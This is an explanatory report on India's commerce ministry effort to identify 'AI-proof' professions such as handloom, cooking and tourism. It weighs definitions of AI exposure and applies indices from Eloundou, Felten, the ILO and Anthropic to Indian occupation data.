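# India's search for "AI-proof" jobs and sectors

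## What Piyush Goyal announced and what is known of the work

On 23 October 2026 Piyush Goyal, India's minister of commerce and industry, told a group of Indian researchers and students in Berlin that he had assigned his ministry to identify professions that are "AI-proof". He meant work in which artificial intelligence can make people more efficient without necessarily replacing them. He gave handicrafts, handloom weaving, the culinary arts and tourism as examples of fields where India could lead the world.

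Most of the current worry about jobs concerns generative AI, software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images or code and produces new material of the same kind on request. It can draft a letter, answer a customer or write a program, so it first affects software and call-centre work, which employ a great many people in India. Weaving and kitchen work seem, at first sight, much less exposed.

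### The remarks in Berlin

Goyal was on a trade visit to Germany and the Netherlands from 22 to 27 October with representatives of about 100 businesses and startups, according to Prokerala's *India, Germany to strengthen cooperation between industries amid FTA push* (2026), and on the first day he and the German economy minister discussed AI, semiconductors and green hydrogen, among other things. He met the researchers and students the next day. Much of what he said there was about how to persuade Indian scientists abroad to come home, but he also spoke about the "AI-proof" professions.

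Two news agencies reported the remarks in nearly the same words: the Press Trust of India (PTI), in The New Indian Express' *Commerce ministry identifying AI-proof professions, sectors where India can take global lead* (2026), and ANI, in Webindia123's *Piyush Goyal asks ministry to identify AI-proof professions* (2026). "I got my ministry to start working on what are the AI-proof professions," Goyal said. He said the country had to plan for many millions of people, and so had to ask in which sectors AI can "at max add to efficiency" and not necessarily replace the "[human workforce]". Both agencies put those last two words in brackets, which marks them as an editor's addition. The addition is surely a fair guess at his meaning, but the nearest thing to an official definition of "AI-proof" is still this one incomplete spoken sentence.

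That passage also shifts from professions, which Goyal asked his ministry for, to sectors, which he gave as examples. The difference matters for anyone who has to draw up a list. A task is a single activity, such as threading a loom or answering a guest's email. An occupation is the set of tasks one worker does. A sector is a group of businesses that employs people in many occupations. A hotel, for example, needs cooks, cleaners, a bookkeeper and a reservations clerk. AI could take over most of the clerk's job and leave the cook's almost untouched, though both work in tourism.

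The four fields were also only examples. In PTI's account, he named them when someone asked him what the initiative was for, and the agency introduced them with the word "including". He spoke of "many, many areas" in which India has special strengths. Some headlines on 24 October presented the identification as complete. Hindustan Times' *Piyush Goyal identifies India's ‘AI-proof’ sectors* (2026) attributed it to the minister himself. The Hindi press put the work in the future. The headline in Amar Ujala (2026), a daily newspaper, said the identification of professions AI does not affect "will happen", and the one in Moneycontrol Hindi (2026), a business news site, said a ministry "will identify" them. PTI and ANI used the present tense, which best fits Goyal's own statement that he had got his ministry to "start working". That statement establishes that he gave an instruction, but gives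 no sign that anyone had finished, or agreed, a list.

Goyal said of handicraft and handloom that "no amount of AI can replace that", but neither agency quotes him making so strong a claim about cooking or tourism, his other two examples. They only paraphrase him as saying that India could take a leading position in those fields and that traditional skills and human creativity remain important. A country's strength in a field is separate from the field's resistance to AI, so an exercise that looks for both will need evidence for each. India leads in software services, for example, yet those services face pressure from AI. Plenty of work that AI cannot do, such as repairing roofs, offers no prospect of global leadership.

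In explaining the need for the work, Goyal cited the scale of planning for a country of 1.4 billion people, the traditional skills that many Indians acquire, and, in PTI's account, a large pool of talent and a youthful population. The country's size is a reason to plan, and its youthful population is a reason to do so quickly, since many people are still choosing a trade. Only the point about traditional skills bears on which jobs are safe, and Goyal gave no evidence for it. He said incentives for the chosen sectors would come through various initiatives, some led by government and others by private business.

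Goyal's own post on X about the meeting, which The New Indian Express reproduced, mentions support for Indian talent abroad and a platform for innovators and startups at trade fairs, but not the "AI-proof" exercise. The public record of the exercise therefore comes from two news agencies' accounts of what they heard at the meeting.

### What followed

Press coverage up to early December 2026 has not reported a list, method, timetable or budget, or named an official or committee in charge. The ministry may still have produced something, since newspapers don't cover much of what ministries do. A first document would most likely appear in a written answer in Parliament or a notice on the ministry's website, and a reader who needs to be certain can check both.

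Goyal has since spoken to young audiences. On 3 November he addressed students at a Delhi college, and IANS's *Piyush Goyal urges youth to be ambitious* (2026) reports a speech about exports, growth and the goal of making India a developed country by 2047, with no reference to AI. On 20 November he told graduates at the University of Delhi's convocation that they must keep learning and adapting as technologies such as AI reshape industries and workplaces. That advice is a little at odds with a search for work that will not require adapting. IANS's *Pursue your dreams, help build Viksit Bharat 2047* (2026) does not mention professions that AI will spare, but agency reports of speeches are short and leave much out, so the omission does not show a change of policy.

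Prime Minister Narendra Modi made the most similar remarks at the National Skill Convocation in Lucknow, where he argued that AI cannot replace skilled workers. He pointed to chikankari, the city's hand embroidery, as the kind of skill that once made India's name in the world. Deccan Chronicle's *PM Modi Says AI Cannot Replace Skilled Workers* (2026) reported the remarks on 21 November, and Hindustan Times' *India’s skills will protect jobs from AI* (2026) followed a day later. His craft example is close to Goyal's, but his argument is somewhat different, because he said workers are protected by their skills, while Goyal said they are protected by their sector. An electrician, for example, can take the same skill from a hotel to a factory. If skills are what protect people, the ministry should be asking which abilities hold their value and how people acquire them, instead of listing sectors.

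### What Goyal had said earlier in 2026

In June Goyal had seen much less need to plan for AI. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Become Job Creator For India, Not A Threat* reported on 8 June that he told an event in Mumbai that India "need not be worried" and that the "AI ghost" would cool down. He compared AI to Y2K, the fault that threatened older computer programs at the turn of the century because they stored years as two digits. Indian software firms won a great deal of repair work from it, and Goyal said the industry never looked back. He expected AI to create work in the same way, because people would have to build applications with it and clean up the bots that hackers planted.

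Goyal anticipated the objection that AI might do the cleaning up as well. He said another AI would then find new ways to plant bots, the contest would go on, and the human mind would remain supreme. This does not quite answer the objection, because an endless contest between attackers and defenders guarantees endless work, but not necessarily for people. The Y2K repairs needed human programmers because nothing else could read and rewrite the code. Generative AI can now do both, so the analogy with Y2K fails to show that the work will create jobs.

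Ten days later, on 18 June, Goyal said at the VivaTech fair in Paris that AI can never replace human intelligence, values, culture and traditions, and that technological progress would open new career paths (Prokerala, *India is a compelling case for world on AI*, 2026). His mention of culture and traditions anticipates his remarks on handloom in Berlin. On 6 July, after meeting a delegation from Google, he spoke about what AI could do for small businesses, startups and exporters (Prokerala, *AI, digital technologies can empower MSMEs, startups and exporters*, 2026). On 15 October, eight days before Berlin, he urged young Indians to take up emerging technologies and keep upgrading their skills (Odisha Diary, *Union Minister of Commerce and Industry Piyush Goyal Calls on Youth*, 2026).

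This was the government's general line too. A February 2026 document from the Press Information Bureau (PIB) presents AI as an opportunity for India's talent that generates new roles and raises productivity. The sectors it lists as sources of new jobs include animation, visual effects, gaming and comics, with a projection of nearly 2 million jobs by 2030. Much of that work is making images, which generative AI can also do. The February document and the minister's October examples therefore point young people towards very different kinds of work, and nobody in government appears to have explained publicly how the two fit together.

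The Berlin remark is strictly consistent with all this. AI could create more jobs than it destroys across the whole economy and still eliminate particular occupations, so a minister who expects an overall gain can sensibly want to know where the losses will fall. But the emphasis changed between June and October, since the instruction to list safe professions makes sense only if some professions are unsafe. The source of the hoped-for jobs also changed. In June it was the technology itself, through work such as building applications and removing bots, whereas the Berlin examples are all fields that existed long before computers.

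In Mumbai in June, Goyal described asking two AI platforms for a research report on the same subject. He concluded that AI "can add to efficiency", but that the user has to read every line. In Berlin, he used the same phrase to describe "AI-proof" sectors, where AI would add to efficiency without necessarily replacing people. By that test, the office researcher qualifies as well as the weaver, at least while AI output needs checking. Goyal presumably did not intend this, but it shows that the test excludes little and that whether a job passes can depend on how many errors the software makes in a given year.

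### Which ministry controls what

The instruction went to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, which mainly handles trade and industrial policy. It negotiates trade agreements, sets the rules for exports and imports, and works with export promotion councils, which represent exporters in each line of goods. Goyal met representatives of these councils within days of the Berlin speech to discuss tariffs, supply chains and new regulations in foreign markets, according to Prokerala's *Piyush Goyal calls for collective efforts to make Indian products globally competitive*. The ministry is also responsible for startups and intellectual property, including geographical indications, which reserve a product's name for goods from a particular place. Many Indian crafts have this protection.

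These powers are more useful for selling handwoven saris abroad than for helping the people who weave them. The handloom and handicraft programmes belong to the Ministry of Textiles, which Goyal used to head, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Piyush Goyal*, but which now has a different minister. Tourism also has its own ministry, which shares responsibility with the state governments. No single ministry is responsible for cooking. The tourism ministry oversees the national network of hotel-management institutes, while the food regulator that licenses commercial kitchens answers to the health ministry.

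The Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship is responsible for training, and the Ministry of Labour and Employment, under Mansukh Mandaviya, is responsible for protecting workers. Mandaviya had addressed AI's effect on work before Goyal spoke in Berlin. On 28 September he called for continuous reskilling and for dialogue between employers and workers as technology changes their jobs, according to Business Standard's *Labour Minister Mandaviya calls for continuous reskilling amid AI boom* (2026). The ANI account of the Berlin remarks does not name either ministry as a partner in the exercise. The commerce ministry can compile a list of professions without them, but it would need them to train weavers or cooks, or to pay for that training.

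It would also need the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation, which runs the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS), India's official household survey of employment and earnings. The survey records a worker's occupation separately from the industry that employs them, so an analyst can count cooks wherever they work, or everyone who works in hotels and restaurants.

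## Choosing a definition of "AI-proof"

Whether to count occupations or industries depends on what "AI-proof" means, and the two news agencies that reported Goyal's remarks differ on that. PTI's report in The New Indian Express describes AI as improving efficiency "without necessarily replacing human workers", while the summary of ANI's report on Webindia123 omits "necessarily". Omitting the word excludes any field in which AI replaces anybody, while including it admits almost any field in which some people keep their jobs. Both agencies also wrote of professions "less vulnerable" to AI, which is a matter of degree and much easier to defend than "proof".

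Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. It does not show whether anyone will lose work. Replacement means that AI or a machine does work an employer used to pay a person for, so the same output needs fewer people. Augmentation means that AI raises what a worker produces while the worker remains necessary. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) compares customer service representatives with interior designers. AI can do part of the work in both occupations, but designers have more unstructured tasks and must visit worksites more often, so the bank's economists expect AI to augment designers more than it replaces them. A ranking based only on exposure could score the two occupations about the same.

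### Tasks, occupations or sectors

AI takes over particular tasks, so a definition of "AI-proof" naturally starts with tasks. An analyst can judge with some confidence whether software can answer a hotel guest's email. It is harder to judge whether the hotel will still need a reservations clerk, because that depends on what else the clerk does and who could do it instead. If AI takes over half of each of two clerks' work, the hotel may keep only one of them, even though AI could not do all of either job.

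But nobody trains for a single task, and India has little data on tasks. The Isaac Centre for Public Policy at Ashoka University has called for data linking occupations, tasks and skills in the Indian labour market, comparable to O*NET, the US database of what workers in each occupation do. Occupations are more practical because people choose them, colleges teach them and the official survey counts them. Sectors suit a commerce ministry best, since governments usually design incentives and trade agreements around industries.

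Studying a whole sector also takes account of demand, which a study of tasks can miss. AI might reduce a souvenir painter's income without changing any of the painter's tasks, because shops can stock cheap prints of machine-made images. The sensible course is to start with tasks, use them to judge occupations, and then examine the sector's sales.

The government has a precedent for this in the *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) by NITI Aayog, its policy think tank. The roadmap applies a "work-worker-workforce" framework to the technology sector, examining how AI affects the parts of each role, then how job profiles evolve, then how organisations' structures change. It concludes that technology jobs could grow to 10 million and customer service jobs to 3.1 million if India "acts strategically". That condition makes the figures hard to use as a forecast, but the method would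 work as well for hotels as for software firms.

### The IIT Madras white paper

Three days after Goyal spoke in Berlin, news agencies reported on *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, a white paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The researchers think that looking at entire professions can obscure how AI changes work and whom it affects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may automate specific tasks, not entire jobs* (2026). This is close to a direct objection to Goyal's remarks, although the coverage does not connect the two.

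The IIT Madras white paper criticises public debate for reducing the matter to "a single binary", whether AI will take a given job or not. It proposes four levels instead, which Prokerala's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026) lists as task, job, occupation and labour-market outcome. A job here means a single post, such as that of one hotel reservations clerk, whereas the occupation covers all reservations clerks. The labour-market outcome is what happens to clerks' employment and pay. A change at one level need not cause a change at the next, and much of the disagreement about AI and jobs comes from people treating evidence about tasks as evidence about employment.

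The researchers then sort Indian jobs into two regimes. In one, AI has automated most of the skills a job used to require, and the person mainly checks the result. In the other, the person still does the work and uses AI as a tool. Both regimes include workers AI has not replaced, so both could meet the minister's criterion, but a young person choosing a career would probably want to know which to expect.

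The Indian evidence comes from business process outsourcing (BPO, the industry that includes call centres), manufacturing, small businesses, sanitation, financial services, law and software engineering. The researchers report that every job in their sample has had to be "reimagined". In some jobs, AI helped with particular tasks. In others, employers moved tasks between people or machines, or created a new role for operating the machine. The list omits handicrafts, cooking and tourism, although some craft workshops would count as small businesses. The cases also seem to come from places where AI had already arrived, so they cannot show how common such changes are across India. The researchers accept much of this and describe their categories as hypotheses, which they intend to test with evidence reviews and fieldwork among employers and workers.

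They found five recurring reasons why the division of work between people and AI changes: to cut costs, to gain abilities that only the most advanced AI provides, to meet regulations, to remove people from dangerous work, and to repair service quality after an earlier attempt at automation failed. The goal of removing people from dangerous work complicates any list of jobs to protect. If a machine can do dangerous sanitation work, replacing the people who do it is at least partly a success, and a ministry should not want that work to be "AI-proof". The need to repair service quality shows that employers sometimes automate too much and have to reverse it, so a job that disappears in one year's figures may return.

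The objection to a yes-or-no question is a good one, but ministries still have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a training course. The four levels can make the grounds for such a decision clear, so that officials can change it when one of those grounds changes.

According to Deshmukh (2026), in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*, a Japanese-language summary of a report in The Hindu, the paper acknowledges that it barely covers changes in job quality because Indian data are so limited. Automation has created new roles, such as robot operators and specialists who take over cases that AI cannot settle, but existing surveys do not systematically track whether these are stable jobs or piece-rate work. Further research is also needed on pay, workplace monitoring, the pace of work, stress and responsibility for errors.

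Junior staff have traditionally learned judgement by doing repetitive work. Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026) quotes researchers who compare this to an apprenticeship. If AI takes over tasks such as resetting passwords and reviewing basic contracts, employers could redesign junior posts around supervising it, or they could hire fewer juniors. The researchers do not know which employers will choose. A senior occupation could therefore look safe for some years while beginners lose their way of entering it.

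### Today's AI or tomorrow's, and at what wage

An analyst who judges work against the AI of 2026 can at least observe what the technology does, while predictions of what it will do have a poor record. The International Monetary Fund pointed out in 2024 that high-skill occupations "previously considered immune to automation" now faced disruption, The Federal reported. A list of safe professions compiled in 2016 would very probably have included programming. Ten years later, *AI and Jobs*, a study by the Delhi economic think tank ICRIER, describes Indian software firms as relying on the standardised, repeatable tasks in which generative AI brings rapid gains.

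The same history is also the best argument for looking ahead, even though forecasts are uncertain. Someone who starts training as a cook in 2027 could still be working in 2065, and a judgement about present technology covers very little of that career. Evidence on adoption can reasonably support a judgement about five years ahead, but not much further. A ten-year judgement is also worth making, provided that officials label it as a guess and do not commit money based on it alone.

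What AI can do only partly determines which jobs are AI-proof, because employers do not buy every machine that works. *AI Adoption* (2024), a discussion document from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school, lists four considerations: how mature the technology is, whether it repays its cost, how much harm its errors could do, and whether anyone can explain its decisions. The technology has matured greatly since then, but a firm must still change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

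Low wages protect jobs most where AI needs a physical machine. If a kitchen robot costs 1.2 million rupees and lasts five years, it costs 20,000 rupees a month before repairs and electricity. A restaurant that pays a worker 30,000 rupees a month for the same work would save money by buying the robot, while one that pays 12,000 would not. Low wages offer much less protection against software, since a firm can run another copy for little extra money. The opinion column *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't* (Aiyar, 2026) describes bots that call customers and close loans at the Indian lender Bajaj Finance. One company's practice cannot establish how many jobs have been lost, but it shows that Indian wages are not low enough to keep such software out.

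The IIT Madras researchers found that large companies can afford to fit advanced AI to their own systems, while small ones depend more on narrow or subsidised tools, according to Deshmukh. AI also tends to perform worse in Indian languages when a conversation is subtle or moves between languages. Both problems would delay adoption in a small workshop or guesthouse.

Likely adoption is therefore a better guide than technical ability to what workers will experience, though it requires more guesswork. An uncomfortable result is that, by this test alone, some work would count as "AI-proof" because it pays too little for anyone to automate it. *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, an ICRIER paper that uses the official survey and other Indian databases, finds that the risk of displacement is limited "for now" in sectors with many workers and low productivity. The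 concern there is that workers will miss the gains from AI.

### What "proof" would promise

The strictest definition, that AI has no effect at all, would rule out nearly everything. Even a weaver who uses a phone to translate a foreign buyer's message would not qualify. This definition also conflicts with Goyal's position, since he wants AI to add to efficiency in the chosen sectors.

Defining "AI-proof" as no net loss of jobs is closer to his purpose, since he spoke of planning for many millions of people. But the count has to include jobs that employers stop offering as well as those they cut. ICRIER surveyed 651 information technology firms in ten Indian cities between November 2025 and January 2026. Its report with OpenAI identified no mass layoffs, according to Anand in *AI and Jobs in India*, but did find that AI was changing how firms hire. Judged only by layoffs, software work looks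 safe on that evidence, though a graduate looking for a first job might reasonably disagree. OpenAI sells AI, so other surveys would be useful, but that is no reason to dismiss this one.

Pay can fall even where employment holds up. If people who lose call-centre jobs become tourist guides, each guide may earn less because more of them are competing for the same visitors, although AI has not changed the guides' tasks. This is a serious risk for any occupation that the government publicly recommends as a refuge. Many craft workers and guides work for themselves, and their earnings vary with seasons, festivals and the price of materials, so analysts will struggle to isolate AI's effect. They should interpret the results cautiously, but the definition should still include pay.

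### Testing the minister's criterion

Goyal's criterion assumes that greater efficiency and secure employment can go together. They can, but only if sales grow enough. The number of workers a business needs follows from a simple identity:

labour needed = output ÷ output per worker

Suppose AI helps each worker in a craft business to produce 25% more, perhaps by handling orders and preparing designs. If sales stay the same, four people can now produce what five did, so the fifth has no work even though no machine can do the craft itself. If sales rise by 10%, the business needs 1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88 of its former labour, a fall of 12%. It could shorten everyone's hours instead of dismissing people, but it would have to sell 25% more to avoid any loss of work.

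Whether it can do so depends partly on how strongly buyers respond to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 0.5%, and if it is 1.5, the quantity rises by about 1.5%. People buy hardly any more salt when it gets cheaper, while lower air fares attract passengers who would otherwise stay at home.

Now assume that prices fall in step with productivity. When output per worker rises by a factor of 1.25, the price drops to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80% of what it was. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of 1.25 to the power e. Dividing by output per worker gives the change in employment:

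employment after ÷ employment before = 1.25^e ÷ 1.25 = 1.25^(e − 1)

| Elasticity (e) | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1.0 | +25% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

The same gain in efficiency from the same technology thus destroys jobs in one market and creates them in another. Whether "AI adds to efficiency without replacing workers" depends on the customers as well as the work.

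Economists call the favourable case a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that using coal more efficiently raised total coal consumption. Goldman Sachs found some sign of it in the United States, where AI added about 9,000 jobs a month over the previous year in occupations it could augment. Across the labour market, however, AI reduced monthly job growth by about 16,000, and the losses fell mainly on younger and less experienced workers. These effects are small for such a large economy, and they are weak evidence of how buyers of Indian textiles or holidays would respond.

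The assumption about prices is optimistic too. If labour makes up only half the cost of a product, a 25% gain in output per worker lowers the total cost by 10%, not 20%, because other costs, such as yarn or rent, stay the same. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by about 17% and employment falls by about 6%. If the owner keeps the savings as profit, there is no price cut to raise sales.

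Goyal's other condition, that India should be able to lead the world in the chosen fields, matters here because new foreign customers can provide the sales growth that keeps efficiency gains from reducing employment. Demand for an individual exporter's work may also respond strongly to price, because a lower price wins buyers from competitors in other countries. This advantage shrinks if those competitors adopt the same tools and cut their prices too.

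Employers also have some choice over whether AI augments or replaces workers. Kumar and Narayanan warn in *AI and the Future of Work in India* that companies may replace workers in low-value services to cut costs. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that governments and firms can steer AI towards tools that complement people, partly by creating corporate demand for such tools and demonstrating that they work, according to Prokerala's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026). If he is right, a ministry that only sorts professions into safe and unsafe overlooks how its own policy could change which ones are safe.

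### Why work may stay human

Most claims that a job is safe from AI rest on one or more of five reasons: dexterity, physical presence, buyers' preference for people, law and low wages. Some of these reasons are likely to hold for much longer than others.

Crafts and cooking are usually called AI-proof because they require dexterity. People adjust to a loose thread or an unevenly ripe tomato without much thought, and robots have struggled to do the same. But companies are now collecting examples to train them. *These Indian Workers Are Teaching Robots How to Be Human* (Pereira, 2026) describes Indians who earn about 250 rupees an hour for wearing cameras while they do household chores, so that AI systems can learn to clean, cook and move about. An essay from the Kautilya School of Public Policy cites a Morgan Stanley projection that a humanoid robot could cost as little as $15,000 by 2050,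 if the technology accelerates, production expands and supply chains are mostly Chinese. Those are large conditions, and 2050 is far off. Dexterity will probably protect most such work for five years, but confidence should fall quickly after that, because a skill one robot has learned can be copied to others.

Software alone cannot do a job that requires physical presence, but a business can sometimes remove that requirement. For example, a hotel can let guests check in on their phones instead of replacing its receptionist with a robot. Hotels could make this change within a year or two, but serving meals and cleaning rooms would still require physical work.

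Buyers' preference for work done by people is harder to predict. Someone may pay extra for a cloth because a person wove it, or for a tour because they like the guide. This preference could last for generations and might even strengthen as machine-made goods become more common, but a convincing imitation could weaken it quickly. It protects income only while buyers can recognise human work and will pay more for it. Evidence on handmade goods is needed to establish how often they do.

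Legal requirements can change fastest of all, and they can be added or removed. A regulator may require a qualified person to sign a document or take responsibility for food safety, and a new rule can end that requirement on a fixed date. Even while the requirement is in force, it may call for only one signature on a file that ten people used to prepare.

Low wages are the least attractive protection against automation. This protection weakens as machines become cheaper, and also if policy succeeds in raising wages. A government that wants weavers to earn more should therefore not count their low pay among the reasons their work is safe.

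### A working definition

This report calls an occupation in a given sector "AI-proof" if, over five years, the AI that employers, customers and competitors are likely to adopt would not push either the number of people working in it or their inflation-adjusted earnings below the level they would otherwise reach. The report also makes a more tentative judgement at ten years.

This definition is stricter than Goyal's wording, since it includes pay and lost openings for beginners, but it allows AI to change the work a great deal. Any occupation that passes should be listed with the reasons it is protected, so that officials know what to watch. Occupations for which the evidence is missing should be marked "unknown", and India may have many of them.

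Comparing an occupation with what would happen to it without AI matters because some occupations are growing or shrinking for other reasons. AI here includes the robots it controls, but not older machinery such as motorized power looms. Hand weaving could therefore count as AI-proof and still lose work to power looms.

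## Measuring which Indian occupations AI can affect

An analyst needs to know how much of an occupation's work AI can do before judging whether AI will reduce employment or pay in it. Most researchers measure this in roughly the same way. They list the tasks in an occupation, or the abilities it requires, rate what AI can do with each, and combine the ratings into one exposure score. To use the score in India, they have to match it to the occupation codes in the official survey. To describe a whole sector, they weight each occupation's score by how many people work in it.

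The way an analyst combines the ratings can change the result a great deal. Suppose a handloom weaver has four tasks with these invented ratings, where 0 means that AI cannot help and 1 means that it can do the whole task:

| Task | AI rating | Share of working time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weaving | 0.1 | 70% |
| Preparing yarn | 0.1 | 20% |
| Drawing designs | 0.5 | 5% |
| Answering buyers | 0.7 | 5% |

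The weaver's exposure is 0.35 if every task counts equally and 0.15 if tasks are weighted by the time they take. The lower figure better describes the weaver's day, but calculating it requires data on how people spend their working time, which India largely lacks.

### Two older indices still in use

The earlier index, from *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021), is based on ratings of abilities instead of tasks. A crowd of raters judged how closely each of ten AI applications, such as speech recognition and image generation, matched each of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity. The researchers then turned these ratings into scores for about 800 US occupations, weighting them by how much each occupation depends on each ability, as recorded in O*NET.

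Abilities are broad, though. Call-centre agents and tour guides both need oral comprehension, so progress in speech recognition raises both their scores, even though guides also have to lead tourists through crowded markets. Rankings also depend on the AI application. In later versions of the index, telemarketers rank first for exposure to language models and interior designers rank first for image generation.

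Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked about tasks directly. They wanted to know whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could do this, and partly exposed if it would take extra software built on top of the LLM. The researchers calculated three scores for each occupation:

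- α (alpha) is the share of tasks that are directly exposed.
- β (beta) adds half the share of tasks that need extra software.
- ζ (zeta) adds the whole of that share.

A clerk might have ten equally important tasks, two of them directly exposed and four exposed only with extra software. The clerk would score 0.2 if the software tasks were left out, 0.4 if they counted half and 0.6 if they counted fully. The main measure, β, counts them half because somebody still has to invest in the software. Across US occupations, β averaged 0.30 when people did the rating and 0.34 when an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 did.

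The human and machine labels for direct exposure matched on about 81% of tasks, which is only modestly better than chance. Each set marked about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who picked tasks at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The labels agreed more closely on whole occupations, probably because errors on single tasks partly cancel out in an average. A ministry could therefore trust the broad ranking of occupations more than the rating of any one task.

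The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge could bias their judgements. Barbers score fairly high on exposure. The researchers find this curious and link it to the fact that tasks are not weighted by importance. Presumably, keeping accounts and making appointments count for too much relative to cutting hair.

### The International Labour Organization's index

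*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) presents an index for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, that does not depend on O*NET. The researchers started from Poland's official classification, which lists nearly 30,000 tasks. They sampled 2,861 of these and surveyed 1,640 Polish workers, who rated tasks from their own broad fields. Experts reviewed many of the ratings, and the team used AI models to reconcile the two sets of opinions. An AI system then used the adjusted ratings as examples to score the tasks in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. The researchers checked by hand any score that differed greatly from the ILO's 2023 index.

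The ILO index groups occupations by their average task score and by how much the scores vary. Data entry clerks average 0.70 with little variation, which places them in Gradient 4, the most exposed group. An occupation with a low average can still fall in Gradient 1, the lowest of the four exposed groups, if some of its tasks score much higher than the rest. Below the gradients come "minimal exposure" and "not exposed", and most of the work in the fields Goyal named belongs there:

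| Occupation | Average score | Category |
|---|---:|---|
| Travel consultants and clerks | 0.56 | Gradient 3 |
| Hotel receptionists | 0.51 | Gradient 3 |
| Hotel managers | 0.37 | Gradient 1 |
| Travel guides | 0.32 | Minimal exposure |
| Waiters | 0.28 | Minimal exposure |
| Chefs | 0.25 | Not exposed |
| Cooks | 0.18 | Not exposed |
| Potters | 0.18 | Not exposed |
| Weaving and knitting machine operators | 0.16 | Not exposed |
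| Kitchen helpers | 0.13 | Not exposed |
| Textile and leather handicraft workers | 0.13 | Not exposed |
| Sewing and embroidery workers | 0.12 | Not exposed |
| Hotel and office cleaners | 0.12 | Not exposed |

On these scores, Goyal was right about craft work and cooking, as far as generative AI is concerned. The results for tourism are more mixed. Travel clerks score almost as high as applications programmers (0.57 on average) and far higher than the people who cook and clean for travellers. Textile handicraft workers score almost the same as weaving machine operators, so exposure to generative AI gives no reason to favour handlooms over power looms.

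The scores weight every task in an occupation equally, because neither the Polish nor the international classification records how often people do each task. They also describe what could happen if employers adopted the technology fully, so Gmyrek and colleagues call their estimates an upper threshold. About a quarter of workers worldwide are in the four exposed groups, but the share ranges from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones.

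### What people use AI for

The AI company Anthropic published a measure of "observed exposure" in March 2026, based on how people use its model, Claude. It counts a task as covered if Eloundou and colleagues judged that an LLM could speed it up and if enough people use Claude for it at work. Uses that automate a task count in full, while uses in which a person works with the AI count as half. The researchers then weight the tasks by the time workers spend on them.

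Actual use was well below what the ratings suggested was possible. LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. Coverage was zero for 30% of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data. But Claude's use mostly matched the ratings, with only 3% of it for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as unexposed.

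A score of zero is weak evidence that cooking is safe. It shows that cooks seldom use Claude at work, when their hands are busy, but a restaurant owner could still use other AI to employ fewer cooks. Usage also doesn't show whether Claude succeeded at a task. In January 2026 Anthropic found that the exposure of jobs changes when the calculation includes how often Claude succeeds at a task and how important that task is to the job.

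Data on AI use in India cover programmers much better than cooks or weavers. According to Anthropic, India accounted for 5.8% of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States, but ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Software work made up 45.2% of Indian tasks, the highest share of any country, and more than half of Indian use came from three states and Delhi. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026) reported a rank of 98th in March, with a usage index at 28% of the global average.

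### Matching American scores to Indian jobs

The Isaac Centre for Public Policy at Ashoka University applied the Felten and Eloundou indices to the PLFS in *India's Jobs in Transition*, published on 30 July 2026. To do this, its researchers matched US occupation codes to the 2008 international classification, then to the 1988 version, then to India's 2004 codes, and finally to the 2015 codes that recent rounds of the survey use. For the Eloundou index, they first had to convert newer US codes to older ones.

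This gave the researchers 70 occupation groups, each scored as the simple average of its occupations. Some groups are broad. Cooks, for example, share one with waiters, bartenders, domestic housekeepers, building caretakers and supervisors of cleaners. Those six occupations average about 0.24 on the ILO's scale, while cooks alone score 0.18. Kitchen helpers and fast-food preparers are in another group, with people who clean homes, offices, vehicles and windows.

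India based its occupational classification on the international one, so code 5120 means cooks in both. An analyst could therefore attach the ILO's scores to Indian occupations with far fewer conversions. Using only the recent survey rounds would probably also let the analyst separate cooks from waiters, whom the researchers grouped together to compare years with different codes. The ILO's scores seem a better starting point than the American indices for a new list of "AI-proof" professions.

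### What the Ashoka study found

The Felten and Eloundou indices broadly agree on which Indian occupations are most exposed. Both rank software and database professionals, accounting and other numerical clerks, mathematicians and actuaries, business and finance professionals, and a group of associate professionals among the ten most exposed. The least exposed on both indices are mining and construction labourers, cleaners and food-preparation assistants, welders and moulders, building finishers, building frame workers, and plant operators in mining. Exposure generally rises with education and pay.

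Of the workers in Goyal's fields, only hotel cleaners and kitchen helpers clearly belong at the low end. *India's Jobs in Transition* does not name cooks or handicraft workers at either extreme. The ILO scores suggest that cooks and handicraft workers are also near the low end, but the Ashoka findings alone are not enough to show this.

The researchers also compared both indices with Anthropic's observed exposure. They found correlations of 0.76 for Felten and 0.84 for Eloundou, where 1 would mean that two measures rise and fall exactly together. They concluded that the theoretical measures are closely aligned with real adoption. However, the Eloundou correlation is higher partly because Anthropic uses the Eloundou ratings to decide which tasks can count as covered. Felten's index is a more independent check, although all three measures rely on O*NET.

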